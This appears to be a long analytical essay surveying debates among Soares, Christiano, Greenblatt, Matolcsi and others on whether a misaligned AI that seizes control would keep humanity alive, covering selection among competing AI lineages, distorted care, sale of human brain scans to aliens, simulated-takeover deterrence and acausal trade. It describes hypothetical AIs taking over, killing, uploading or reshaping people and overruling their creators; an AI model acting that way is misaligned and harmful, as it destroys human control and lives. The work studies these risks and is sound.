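Natural selection still acts on people even though they don't try to leave as many descendants as they can. Someone who wants hundreds of children, and has them through sperm donation, will leave more descendants than someone who wants two, and some of those descendants may inherit that desire. A commenter in the 2024 discussion expected the same process among AIs that build other AIs. These AIs would differ in how much they cared about humans and how careful they were about what they built. Those best at seizing resources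 and producing successors like themselves would spread. After enough generations, most AIs would have the values that had spread best, and the commenter thought tiny amounts of care were especially likely to disappear.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) sets out this argument at length, on assumptions that favour humanity: the early superintelligences are fairly nice, strong defences stop any single AI from suddenly seizing control, and an agreement protects the Earth. The author still guesses that most biological humans would die, die out or become uploads, perhaps without clearly consenting, within ten to eighty years. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and a single "grabby" lineage, which expands as fast as it can, is enough to start a competition to expand. The other lineages can be generous while the Solar System has resources to spare, but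 once those run out, the lineages that put the most into expansion will have the most power.

How quickly selection removes care depends on how much the care holds a lineage back. Suppose two lineages of AIs start out equal and would grow at the same rate, but one of them gives up a fraction s of its size in each generation for the sake of its creators. After n generations, its size relative to its rival is

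(1 − s)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ˢⁿ.

| Generations | Relative size if s is one billionth | Relative size if s is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99999% | 37% |
| 500 | 99.99995% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 0.004% |

A lineage that gives up 1% each generation falls to half its rival's size after 69 generations, while one that gives up a billionth takes 693 million. If a generation lasted a week, those periods would be sixteen months and 13 million years.

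A patient AI without rivals gives up about a billionth of its resources or less by sparing its creators, and only once, so selection would barely weaken its care. In a race, sparing them could easily set a lineage back 1% per generation. If industry doubles every month, a lineage loses that much by pausing for about ten hours. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a similar loss in the computer game Factorio, where the player declined to clear native creatures off an oil field and spent a long time finding another.

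Greenblatt objected that selection favours AIs that act to secure long-run power, and that an AI can do this while caring slightly about humans. This holds when caring barely slows its growth. He added that in an all-out race, an AI that gave humans only a millionth or a billionth of its concern might be unable to spare the resources for shelters for them.

A lineage can also lose its care by accident. If each generation has one chance in a thousand of losing it and no chance of getting it back, only 37% of lineages will still have it after a thousand generations, even without competition. AIs could prevent this by copying their goals exactly. But *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* points out that an AI might care about something without caring whether its successors do. It would then have no reason to protect that value when it redesigned itself. Another commenter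 suspected that deliberate design could be worse for small leftover values than blind selection, because AIs that examined their own minds might find and remove those values.

### What could stop the erosion

AIs could agree to stop competing before selection had gone very far. They might inspect one another's code to check that each would keep its promises, or merge into a single system that pursues a mix of their goals. The commenter who made the selection argument would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate this well, but thought the important question was how many generations would pass first. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* warns that even a year could be too long, since fast-running minds might experience it as hundreds or thousands of years.

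The same essay argues that the AIs that still care would have to be dominant when they reached an agreement and stay stronger than any lineage that might break away. It reports an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who considers this an absurd amount of power to give anyone and fears it would prevent valuable change. The author agrees that the power would be extreme but sees no other way to stop the process permanently.

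Saving the creators may take much less than that. After giving up 1% in each of 500 generations, the caring lineage in the table is tiny beside its rival. But if it ends up with even 0.7% of reachable resources, it has nearly 400 million times what everyone together would lose through a month's delay. Once the AIs could make binding deals, it could give the others some of its resources in exchange for leaving its creators alone, if the creators were still alive. Their survival would then depend less on which lineage was winning than on whether any AI had already made the Earth unlivable. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before that happened.

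*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* doubts that any defence of the Earth could hold forever against an attacker that had seized whole galaxies. But the Earth's sunlight would be worth so little to such an attacker that even a modest defence could make the attack a net loss.

If one AI gained a decisive lead over everyone else, as Soares expects, there would be no contest between lineages. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thought it unlikely that a single AI would end up in charge, while another put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80%. A lone winner would still build copies and successors, but it could inspect them and shut down any that abandoned its values. The risk is that it would have won the earlier race by giving up the least for anyone else.

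Patience could also protect an AI's values. An AI that cares about the far future as much as the present can compete exactly as a ruthless rival would, then act on its other values once the contest is over. The commenter who made the selection argument said a lineage can survive with either patience or competitive values. They also expected early AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans, so selection could still change their values until more patient systems appeared.

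A patient AI could still wait too long to save its creators, though. If it behaves like its ruthless rivals until the competition ends, it will help wreck the Earth, and its creators will be dead before it acts on its care for them. It could scan their brains beforehand and run them as uploads later, but many people would call that death.

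## Whether it would be care of a kind the creators want

In the 2023 exchange, Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences "in precisely the right way", people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But the outcome depends on the kind of care as well as the amount, and Soares thinks most kinds an AI might have would not leave its creators alive and well.

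The earlier calculations gave the creators' welfare a low weight but assumed that the AI understood welfare as its creators do. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce an AI that cares about welfare in that sense. An AI that had all human values at a low weight would give people a small version of the future they would choose, but one that had only some of those values, or something resembling them, would give people a future that suited its version of those values.

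They illustrate this with a superintelligence that shares every human value except a liking for novelty, and so works out the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't expect this failure, because engineers who could instil every value but that one could probably also stop the AI from acting before the work was finished. A likelier case is an AI with drives a bit like curiosity and conservationism, which observers might take as a sign that it was becoming humane. Once it was superintelligent, it might pursue its strange version of curiosity without being conscious, and preserve only an edited version of humanity.

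### Wishes, habitats and nematodes

Suppose an AI has millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want", and it devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to that preference. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways this could go badly.

The AI might grant people any wish that fits within a fixed budget of energy and matter, with no guidance or safeguards. Humanity would then last only until somebody wished for its destruction, which would probably happen soon. If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of making that wish, the chance that none of eight billion people would make it is e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000.

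The AI could prevent this by keeping people apart and giving each a separate budget. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that all but the most cautious and thoughtful people would then ruin their minds or their lives. Soares made a similar point in 2023, arguing that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

A small habitable world might be safer, but an AI that satisfied everyone's apparent preferences there would also satisfy their spite and wish for revenge, which they might otherwise have outgrown. It might instead govern people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest. If someone had frozen the values of the 1820s, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. Or the AI might let people change but steer them to suit its own taste, until they became something their ancestors would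 find twisted.

The AI might also decide that all animals count nearly as much as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Soil ecologists estimate that the world's topsoil holds about 4 × 10²⁰ of them, more than 50 billion for each human. Sharing with nematodes would not by itself be a disaster for people. If the AI divided a billionth of reachable resources equally among all these worms and humans, humanity's portion would be roughly the output of two Suns. People would be in danger if the AI wanted the Earth itself for the worms, or if it kept creating more worms and had no particular concern for the humans already alive.

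In the last case, the AI decides it can't spare much physical matter, so it uploads everyone into a simulated world running on a clump of computers in space and leaves them alone. The first uploads to master that world become its dictators and rule it until the stars die out.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions. They expect that nothing like this will even begin to happen, and that if it did, what followed would be much weirder. They think such cases rarely occur to people because we usually deal with other humans, who share so many of our values that nobody has to spell them out.

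Some of these cases are much worse than others. Unlimited wishes would kill everyone, and many people would call an involuntary upload death. But life under the values of the 2020s is roughly what people have now, and nearly everyone would prefer it to dying. So the list is better evidence that the creators would survive on bad terms than that they would die.

### Something close to what they want

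Soares had another reason to doubt that a tiny budget would reach its intended recipients. Even if an AI set aside a trillionth of its resources for X, it might find something close to X that it liked better and spend the resources on that.

Soares gave the example of humans who meet a young alien civilization. They could fulfil the aliens' desires, leave them alone to mature, or influence their development by teaching them the meaning of friendship, and he guessed that they would do the last. Similarly, he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but if the same $5 could do so in a way that eventually led the fish to understand friendship too, he would choose that instead. He therefore doubted that humans devote even a millionth of their resources to giving weak agents what they want, as opposed to what humans would like them to want. If he is right, the human example gives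 less support than Christiano thought, because the creators would need an AI to care about what they actually want, and humans don't show that kind of care for weak agents.

A small model shows why weak care is easy to distort. Let k be how well an outcome gives the creators what they want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let t be how well it suits the AI's other tastes about how people should be. The AI chooses the outcome with the highest value of

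wk + t.

If an alteration to people lowers k by a tenth, the AI will make it when t rises by more than w ÷ 10. When w is one billionth, a taste worth just over one ten-billionth is enough. So although a very weak concern for people can be enough for the AI to make the small sacrifice of keeping them alive, an equally weak preference about how they should live can change what it does with them.

This matters only if the AI has such opinions. An AI whose only interest in people was a single kind impulse would have no reason to improve them. But Christiano's argument relies on messy minds with many preferences, and such a mind is more likely to have other opinions about people too.

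In one form of the distortion that Habryka described, an AI that cared about something human-like might use an exaggerated ideal of a human as its reference point, much as sweets exaggerate the taste of fruit. He speculated that for a language model, the ideal might be a mind far better than any person at producing internet text, and that the AI would see such a mind as much more deserving of kindness than existing people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes, which Redwood Research published, guessed that if some human-related goals survived in an AI that took over, 99% of the time it would run crude simulations of humans who praised its work around the clock.

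Another participant was more hopeful, and bet that exaggerated humans would still be people in the ways that matter. Even so, the AI would need a separate reason to look after the people who already existed.

### Asking before helping

Christiano thought that Soares had misdescribed how ordinary people help others. If the creatures they are trying to help strongly dislike what they are doing, ordinary people try something else. Christiano thought some utilitarians might, without much reflection, "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he considered this an unusual feature of utilitarians. Most people would ask the creatures, learn that they didn't want to die, and so not kill them.

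Christiano asked Soares to imagine humans in the AI's position, about to meet a weaker species that can communicate clearly and has preferences about as coherent as ours. The humans have no reason to kill it. Before they arrive, one member of the species says that humans seem to care a little about being nice, so they may leave the species a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain that humans will have strong opinions about its society and will impose a change as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second speaker would be wrong about humans, because attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, which are enough to rule out killing everyone.

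Soares had in mind a much more demanding standard, extrapolated volition, which means what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more who they wished to be. He agreed that a capable AI could work this out, but doubted whether it would aim at this rather than at what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they want before thinking much about it. He asked what an AI should do with a baby if its goal was to satisfy the baby's preferences, and whether it would let the baby grow up. Christiano answered that an AI doesn't have to fully meet Soares's standard to avoid an outcome that people consider as bad as death.

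Consulting people makes an AI more likely to care for them well, because they can correct some of its mistakes. Suppose caring for people well means getting seven independent questions right, and an AI has an even chance on each. Fewer than one AI in a hundred would get all seven right. But suppose the AI drops any policy that people object to, and people would notice and object to five of the seven possible mistakes. Then the AI only has to get the other two questions right, which one in four would do. People are even more likely to survive if none of the mistakes they would miss are fatal.

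Soares's reply was about mistakes that people miss. He imagined creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent. They approve each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected if anyone had worked out their considered wishes at the start. An AI that stops when people object wouldn't prevent this, because nobody objects. This is a good argument that people could gradually lose much of what they now value, but a weaker argument that they would die, since people who have a say at every step seldom agree to that.

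A commenter made the related point that "we don't want to die" is a simple, deep-seated preference that almost any attempt to read human wishes should pick up. Humans protect many endangered species while doing almost nothing for the wishes of individual animals. An AI could similarly be bad at understanding people and still keep them alive.

An AI might not consult people at all. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that respect for the actual preferences of existing agents is a very narrow target, and that anyone who could expect an AI to have it would have solved 90% of the alignment problem. Greenblatt replied that a weak preference of this kind is reasonably likely to appear without a serious effort at alignment beyond what is commercially useful, since humans also put some weight on respecting existing agents' preferences. The commenter considered this a generalization from one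 example.

Human respect for others' preferences also has limits. A commenter in the same discussion imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality says that the best future is to build a machine that turns them all, including their children, into paperclips. The beings would strongly object to being rescued, but the commenter predicted that a significant part of humanity would demand violent intervention anyway. An AI that respected people the way people respect each other might find some human customs just as intolerable. Still, the humans in this example intervene to keep the beings alive, so it is better evidence that an AI might overrule its creators than that it would kill them.

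Another objection is that people learned to consult those they help partly because they had to. A commenter in the 2024 discussion argued that human care improved over many generations because the recipients of clumsy care pushed back and often had the power to make the carers change. A medieval person with the power of a superintelligence would probably make life miserable for everyone they loved. After a takeover, people could complain to an AI but could not make it change. People can push back earlier, during training, but the commenter thought no known method gives AIs as much correction as human culture gave humans.

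Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could have a goal that refers to humanity indirectly, as "the stuff that those creatures are trying to do", so nobody would have to list every human value and assign it a weight. They think humanity could one day build such a system in principle, but call it a pipe dream with present training methods, especially for a company in a race. Even this goal depends on the right notion of "humanity" and of what people are trying to do. They are discussing an AI that would use all its resources to serve people. An AI that only had to keep people alive with a billionth of its resources could do so with a much rougher version of both notions.

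### Leaving the creators alone

An AI that worries about harming people by helping them can choose not to help. A participant in the 2023 thread made this point to Soares, who had argued that humans would struggle to give aliens power and wisdom in the right order. Anyone afraid of ruining the aliens, the participant replied, could give them neither. The participant added that caring about an alien's preferences can include caring about how the alien would revise them. Doing right by someone would then mean doing what that person means by "doing right".

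This answers several of the cases. If people receive no wishes, nobody can wish for the end of the world. Their values can keep changing as before, and babies can grow up. It also requires less understanding from the AI than Soares's cases do. Soares would presumably reply that an AI with any preference about how people turn out would be tempted to intervene, as he expects humans would be with the young aliens. Whether it intervened would depend on the balance between w and t, and on whether its concern for people included a dislike of interfering.

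However, an AI that had taken over could not leave people entirely alone. If it built shelters, it would have to decide who lived in each one, and perhaps who ran them. It would also have a strong reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which would mean watching them and forbidding some research. Its creators could govern themselves in most other respects. They would be a little like a small country whose powerful neighbour forbids it certain weapons, except that they could never catch up.

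### Keeping people and changing them

Soares came to take more seriously the idea that an AI would warp people rather than kill them. He added that it might instead set limits on them and then give them more power than they had the wisdom to use. He didn't say which view he would settle on. Another participant already expected something like this, at least if no distant civilization paid for anything better.

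His later statements suggest that his view on whether people would survive didn't change much. In a 2025 response to Greenblatt's notes, he wrote that an AI's weak preferences about humans, if it had any, would probably get distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't be what best satisfied them. If they were, he didn't expect the result to be pleasant. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another part of the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare survival to drinking poison and happening to find a brilliant doctor whose unprecedented cure leaves you paralysed from the neck down, and say they would still shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink it.

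How much an alteration matters depends on its size and on whether people agreed to it. An AI that cured ageing would change people a lot, and many would thank it. At the other extreme, Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brains so that they highly approve of it. Everyone would then report being satisfied, so an AI that checked only whether people were content would find nothing wrong. Consulting people protects them only if the AI cares what they would say before it changes them.

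### Outcomes worse than death

If a messy mind can contain a trace of kindness, it can also contain a trace of cruelty or love of power. The commenter who raised this with Christiano thought that, from a selfish point of view, it might be better for the AI to kill everyone than for people to live with the combined effects of its desires.

The earlier model of a mind with a thousand independent parts makes the objection more precise. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind and the same chance of being cruel, the possible minds divide as follows.

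| What the mind contains | Share of minds |
|---|---|
| Kindness only | 23% |
| Cruelty only | 23% |
| Both | 40% |
| Neither | 14% |

Cruelty would need as few resources as kindness, so an AI with even a slight desire to be cruel could act on it. If the AI were also kind, its kindness might not restrain its cruelty. For example, if it cared only about creatures that already existed, it could leave its creators in peace and make new minds to dominate.

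Christiano replied that he was arguing only against indifference, which leaves this possibility open. His estimate of a 50% chance of death already accounted for AIs whose preferences are incompatible with human survival.

He also denied that cruelty was as likely as kindness. Evolution rewarded some spite in humans, but he couldn't see what an AI would gain from spite during training. If an AI made threats, he expected them to be strategic rather than instinctive. The commenter suggested that spite might develop if developers trained AIs against one another to make them competitive, or tried to teach them a sense of fairness or justice, which could easily include a wish to punish. Christiano's argument is also about what training rewards, whereas the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a model can pick up hostility from human writing without being rewarded for it.

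Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely but possible that an AI would actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might end up with strong preferences about them. But he thinks that after reflection it would probably settle on something less specific than a strong preference about the condition of the people now alive. If AIs take over, he puts the chance that motives of this kind cause many deaths at about 8%, and the chance that they cause extinction at 4%. Even if the AI isn't cruel, some agent might also harm people to threaten someone else who cares about them. He thinks this would probably be worse for them than death.

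*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* considers a similar case, a future that follows one human ruler's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning the ruler's considered wishes. It argues that such a future would contain little accidental suffering. Pain probably evolved for a purpose, and a mind designed from scratch for another purpose wouldn't inherit it. If the most efficient design did involve suffering, a ruler who cared even slightly about it could choose another. The essay takes more seriously the argument that some rulers would torture an idealized version of their enemies forever. By the same reasoning, residual care in an AI could prevent suffering that was a by-product of its projects, but not suffering that the AI wanted to cause more than it wanted to avoid.

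The commenter worried that people would read Christiano as predicting a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia. That would make a misaligned AI look tempting to anyone who otherwise expected to die of old age. Christiano thought the much worse outcomes had little to do with misaligned AI in particular, and wasn't sure misalignment made them more likely. The commenter still wanted writers to mention them, because otherwise readers would assume an aligned AI could only be better.

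### The care behind each outcome

The same amount of care can lead to very different outcomes. An AI that wants only to preserve the information in people's brains may never run the copies. One that wants people to live, but not to decide anything, might keep them comfortable in a habitat where nothing important changes. Of the outcomes in the table, a self-governing remnant requires the most specific kind of care, although it may take hardly any more resources than a managed habitat.

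| Outcome | What the AI would have to care about | Would people alive today count it as survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing about people, or some goal that it can satisfy better without them | No |
| Stored minds | Keeping a record of each person, or the chance to use or sell it later | Not unless the AI runs the copies, and many people would say no even then |
| Managed habitat | People staying alive and content, by the AI's standards or those of a fixed date | Yes, though without control over their lives |
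| Altered people | Something that people could become, or their approval after the change | Only if the changes are modest or people agree to them beforehand |
| Self-governing remnant | What existing people want, including their wish to run their own affairs, with no stronger taste for changing them | Yes |

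## Reasons to spare the creators that do not depend on care

An AI that cares nothing for its creators might still keep them alive if it expects to get something in return. The creators have little to offer once they have lost power, so the return would have to come from someone else, such as aliens the AI meets later or a civilization too far away for it ever to meet. An AI might also spare its creators because it takes its own choice as evidence of how distant agents will treat the things it values.

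Anyone making an estimate has to keep these motives separate from care. Greenblatt based his rough odds of human survival, given in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, on trade, this kind of reasoning about evidence, and the chance that AIs would be slightly nice. Reading those odds as the chance of care and then adding something for trade would count trade twice.

### Selling the creators to aliens

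The simplest buyer is an alien civilization that the AI meets as it spreads through space. The AI would scan people's brains before its industry kills them, store the scans, and offer them for sale when it reaches the aliens' territory. Soares called this plausible in the same thread. Another commenter asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many alien civilizations, so some could want humans even if the average one doesn't.

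David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reckons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have taken the Earth. Even if both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light, they could not meet and make the sale for about 50 million years. Storing scans for that long would take almost no resources, whereas sparing living people would slow the AI down in its first months. The prospect of a sale therefore gives the AI a good reason to scan everyone but a much weaker reason to keep anyone alive. That would change if some buyers thought a copy was not the original person and would pay far more for people who had never died.

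The buyer also decides what happens to the people it buys. Soares, commenting under Matolcsi's post, expects few of the bidders to be friends of humanity, and thinks life after a sale would more likely be weird than nice. He thinks "the AI kills us all" fairly describes the whole scenario. Greenblatt pointed out that scans can be copied for free, so a kind buyer might not have to outbid an unkind one. But the AI could still sell another copy to someone else.

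### Simulated takeovers

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a different kind of incentive on the SL4 mailing list. He imagined a rogue AI about to turn the Earth into computers so it can carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places. If friendly AIs were known to simulate rogue AIs to deter them, a real rogue AI would have to wonder whether its own world was a simulation. Nelson thought this had a low but nonzero chance of working. One critic objected that the AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world. Later versions replaced the threat with a bargain between friendly and rogue AIs.

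The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to please whoever is running it. Alexey Turchin wrote *Message to Any Future AI* for a future AI to find. He tells the AI that it is probably inside a simulation with an unknown number of levels, built to test whether it is benevolent to humans.

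Matolcsi worked out what the simulators could offer. Suppose a civilization like ours keeps control of its AI and settles a large part of the universe. It then simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI, in enough detail to fool an AI that has just taken over. If necessary, it could use real planets with fake stars in the sky.

When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building a rival, leave the people alone, and rewrite its own code so that it can't harm them for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it does all this in time, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, provided it doesn't torture anyone. Otherwise, it gets at most a computer to run on.

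An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would lose one planet by sparing its creators in the real world and gain ten by doing so in a simulation. If p is the chance that it is in a simulation, it should spare them when

10p > 1 − p,

which means when p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose half of all civilizations keep control of their AIs, and each of these simulates two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so p is two thirds, and the AI expects to gain about six planets by sparing its creators. If its world turns out to be real, they are still safe, because it has already bound itself.

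Matolcsi acknowledges that ten planets is only an illustration and wouldn't make up for the AI's delay. He proposes that the simulators estimate what each AI expected to lose and offer it considerably more. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach, including territory lost to expanding aliens. If the people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of their shares would cover that loss. He thinks humanity could easily provide ten times as much.

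This arrangement partly avoids the problem of getting an AI to care in the right way. The AI only has to predict what the simulators would reward, which resembles what it did throughout its training. Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving people alone, and would reduce that number for each person it killed. He would give it two if some people survived in permanent freedom, or if it killed everyone but ran uploads of them that he was satisfied were conscious.

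He doesn't expect the offer to prevent deaths during the takeover, and slight care has the same limit. An AI wouldn't destroy Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might well attack the United States if that improved its chance of winning.

### Whether the winners could afford it

Matolcsi was answering Soares's 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares had argued that an AI won't share the universe with its creators just because it reasons well about cooperation. He thought it would cooperate only when this got it more of what it wants, so someone would have to offer it something it wants in return.

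Whoever rewards the AI for sparing its creators need not share a world with it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split reality into branches, and humanity might succeed at aligning AI in some branches and fail in others. People in a successful branch can't send anything to a failed one, but they can devote some of their planets to what the failed branch's AI wants. This kind of exchange, in which each side has to act on its reasoning about what the other would do, is called acausal trade. Matolcsi regards his proposal as essentially acausal trade, with simulations added to make it easier to understand.

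Let q be the share of worlds that succeed, B the fraction of its resources that each one pays, and c the cost of sparing the creators. If the worlds are the same size, the AI gains by accepting when

qB > (1 − q)c.

The number of simulations doesn't appear in this formula. Soares argued that an AI that cares about the total across all worlds would consider only the resources on offer, however many copies of it the winners ran. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideally rational AI, but he would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over may reason more like a human and be more swayed by the thought that it is probably in a simulation.

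Soares's main doubt was about q. He argued that someone might give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of branches. If you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, you can give heads a 50% chance, but the coin won't come up heads half the time. Similarly, humanity's failure may already be almost certain in every branch that starts from today, even though nobody knows it yet. Soares calculated that if success took 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, the winners would struggle to buy the losers a single star even if they offered everything they had.

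The table shows how much the winners would have to pay for a month's delay.

| Even-odds coincidences needed for success | Share of worlds that succeed | Fraction of the winners' resources needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 60 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 59 million |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 57,000 |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 1.8% |
| 36 | 1 in 69 billion | More than everything |
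| 75 | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 600 billion times everything |

If the winners gave a ten-millionth of their resources, that would be enough only if their winning depended on no more than about 12 coincidences. This limit is much stricter than Soares's threshold of 75, because a month's delay loses far more than one star.

Matolcsi replied that the winners don't have to share our history up to the present. A civilization that split off from ours 200 years ago might also want to save people like us. He and Greenblatt also argued that chance makes much more difference than Soares allowed. Suppose Soares's life's work lowers the chance of takeover by one in 10 billion. His birth depended on a little luck a few decades ago, so a little luck must be able to change the outcome in at least that share of worlds. Soares agreed that early luck matters far more than late luck, and said he had meant 75 as a threshold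 rather than an estimate. But if the winners held only one world in 10 billion, they would have to give up a sixth of everything they had to get all the losers a month's delay.

Going further back adds more winners but also more losers for them to save. Soares thought the people most like us would care most about rescuing us, but nearly all of them would be dead too. He thought more distant survivors would have a vast number of other doomed populations to consider.

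### Insurance between civilizations

Greenblatt thought aliens could be among those offering an AI resources in exchange for sparing its creators. If evolved species controlled just 1% of all resources and spent a millionth of that on saving others, they could offer one part in 100 million of all resources, about 600 times what the AI would lose from a month's delay.

Species that keep control of their AI might pay misaligned AIs elsewhere to spare their creators, as a form of insurance. Greenblatt imagined three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control of its AI. Before they know how things will go, they agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs that took over the others to spare their creators. The agreement raises each species' chance of surviving from 50% to 87.5%, because all three survive unless every planet loses control. Each planet risks only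 a small part of what it would gain by keeping control.

Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who asks healthy people to share the cost of cancer treatment. More competent civilizations could see that we were a bad risk and refuse to insure us. Greenblatt answered that civilizations should want to agree to insure each other before learning how competent they are, just as people would be wise to buy health insurance before learning who will fall ill. Soares thought civilizations able to reason this way would find better deals elsewhere.

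He also expected failures to be closely correlated. If all three planets fail or succeed together, the agreement saves nobody and the chance of survival stays at 50%. Greenblatt replied that even a strong correlation could leave enough winners, since a thousandth of the civilizations in our position could easily provide enough resources to save the rest. This seems right if alignment is moderately hard, but if hardly any species manages it, there may be almost no civilizations able to contribute.

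### Whether they would want to

The winners might prefer to use their resources for something else. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe was worth more than two half-sized ones, so giving up planets to save another world would not be worth it. Matolcsi answered that plenty of people would gladly give up a few planets in a future where they win so that their families live in a future where they lose, and that only a small minority of the winners would need to do so. He was annoyed that anyone would warn parents that AI will kill their children and then decline to use a billionth of the universe to prevent it.

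Matolcsi worried that he might feel differently once he was safe, so he wanted to promise now to give up resources later. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thought the adult would probably keep the promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. The commenter doubted that even this would be trivial to future people who could always put more resources to good use.

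Winners who wanted to help could also do so more directly, by recreating the people who died in other worlds and giving them a home, without trading with any AI. Soares thought distant members of an insurance pool might do this, and Habryka wasn't sure he would want to save Earth in a world that had lost rather than recreate it in one that had won. Only someone who wants the original people to survive where they are has a reason to trade with the AI. Many people do want that, but it isn't clear how many still would after a million years of living among uploads and copies.

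Habryka made the more general point that trade can only spread the benefits of success achieved elsewhere. If no civilization ever aligns its AI, there are no winners of this kind to offer a trade. He therefore thought the argument should barely change what people do today, since they would still want to succeed in as many worlds as possible.

### Whether the AI would listen

An AI that gives in to threats invites more of them, so Soares expects a capable one to ignore all threats. He thought some simulation offers were threats, because the simulators would create copies of the AI and treat them badly unless it obeyed. Matolcsi agreed that nobody should do that, and he wants every simulated AI to be glad it exists, including those that refuse the deal. Soares still thought Matolcsi's scheme would threaten an AI that cared about the average experience of all its copies, since the simulators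 would add copies with worse lives than the original.

Soares also objected that the winners wouldn't know what reward to offer. One AI wants paperclips, another wants giant gold obelisks, and so many other goals are possible that the winners might spread the rewards over goals that no real AI has. Matolcsi answered that they could simulate how such AIs arise and reward whichever ones appeared. If 1% of real AIs wanted obelisks, about 1% of the rewards would go towards obelisks, so each kind of AI would still gain by accepting.

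The two argued about this until Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet, to be settled by judges. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares conceded that his argument had been wrong, because the winners could, for example, wait for nearby aliens to build a real misaligned AI and test that one. But he thought this made the simulation unnecessary. The winners could openly offer to buy the aliens from their AI, and if AIs could predict such offers, they would have a reason to keep their creators, or at least copies of them. In his view, the proposal was once again to sell humans to aliens, who might be buying on a whim rather than honouring an agreement. He accepted that the share honouring an agreement was "not vanishingly small".

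An AI could also run simulations of its own. One commenter suggested that an AI that had taken over the universe could reassure its younger self by simulating many young AIs that ruthlessly pursue their goals and come to no harm. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to offer more than humanity does, as well as run the simulations. People will give up ten planets to save the Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally won't give up ten to regain one.

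Some AIs might not take any of this seriously. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might refuse to give up a visible planet for the sake of simulators it can't observe. A commenter compared this to how people treat crows. If crows had become the dominant species in some other world, their descendants might reward us for treating crows well, yet hardly anyone is kind to crows for that reason. Matolcsi thought the crows' descendants would have little interest in the matter, while some future humans might remember fearing that AI would kill their families. Still, the example shows that a capable mind can easily ignore this kind of argument.

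Greenblatt raised the problem that, when the AI has to decide whether to delay, it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilizations will do. If it can't, its choice doesn't depend on whether they would reward it for delaying, so they have no reason to offer a reward. A public promise might help, because it is evidence that even an AI at that stage could read. Matolcsi wrote his post partly to provide such evidence.

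### Evidence about distant agents

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on agents reasoning alike, and requires no payment or simulation. For example, two people in separate rooms reason almost identically, and each can keep $1 or give the other $5. If one decides to give, that is strong evidence that the other will too, although neither can influence the other. ECL applies the same reasoning to a universe so large that it contains many agents who think alike but want different things. An AI that accepts ECL would give some weight to what distant agents value, because doing so is evidence that they give some weight to what it values.

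Lukas Finnveden suggests in *Implications of ECL* that such an AI might give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. This would require some distant agents to care more about preserving civilizations like ours than about other uses of the same resources. If they valued possible minds as much as existing ones, ECL would make the AI more generous without giving it a reason to spare its creators.

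The AI's choice also has to be evidence about what agents with very different values will do. Finnveden guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that a person's decision is at least 10% as much evidence about those who don't share their values as about those who do. The figure could be much lower between an AI and an evolved species. But even very weak evidence might be enough. Suppose an AI that spares its creators becomes more confident, by one in a million, that distant civilizations with as many resources as it has will devote a ten-thousandth of them to its goals. It then expects to gain the equivalent of one part in 10 billion of its resources, six times what it loses through a month's delay.

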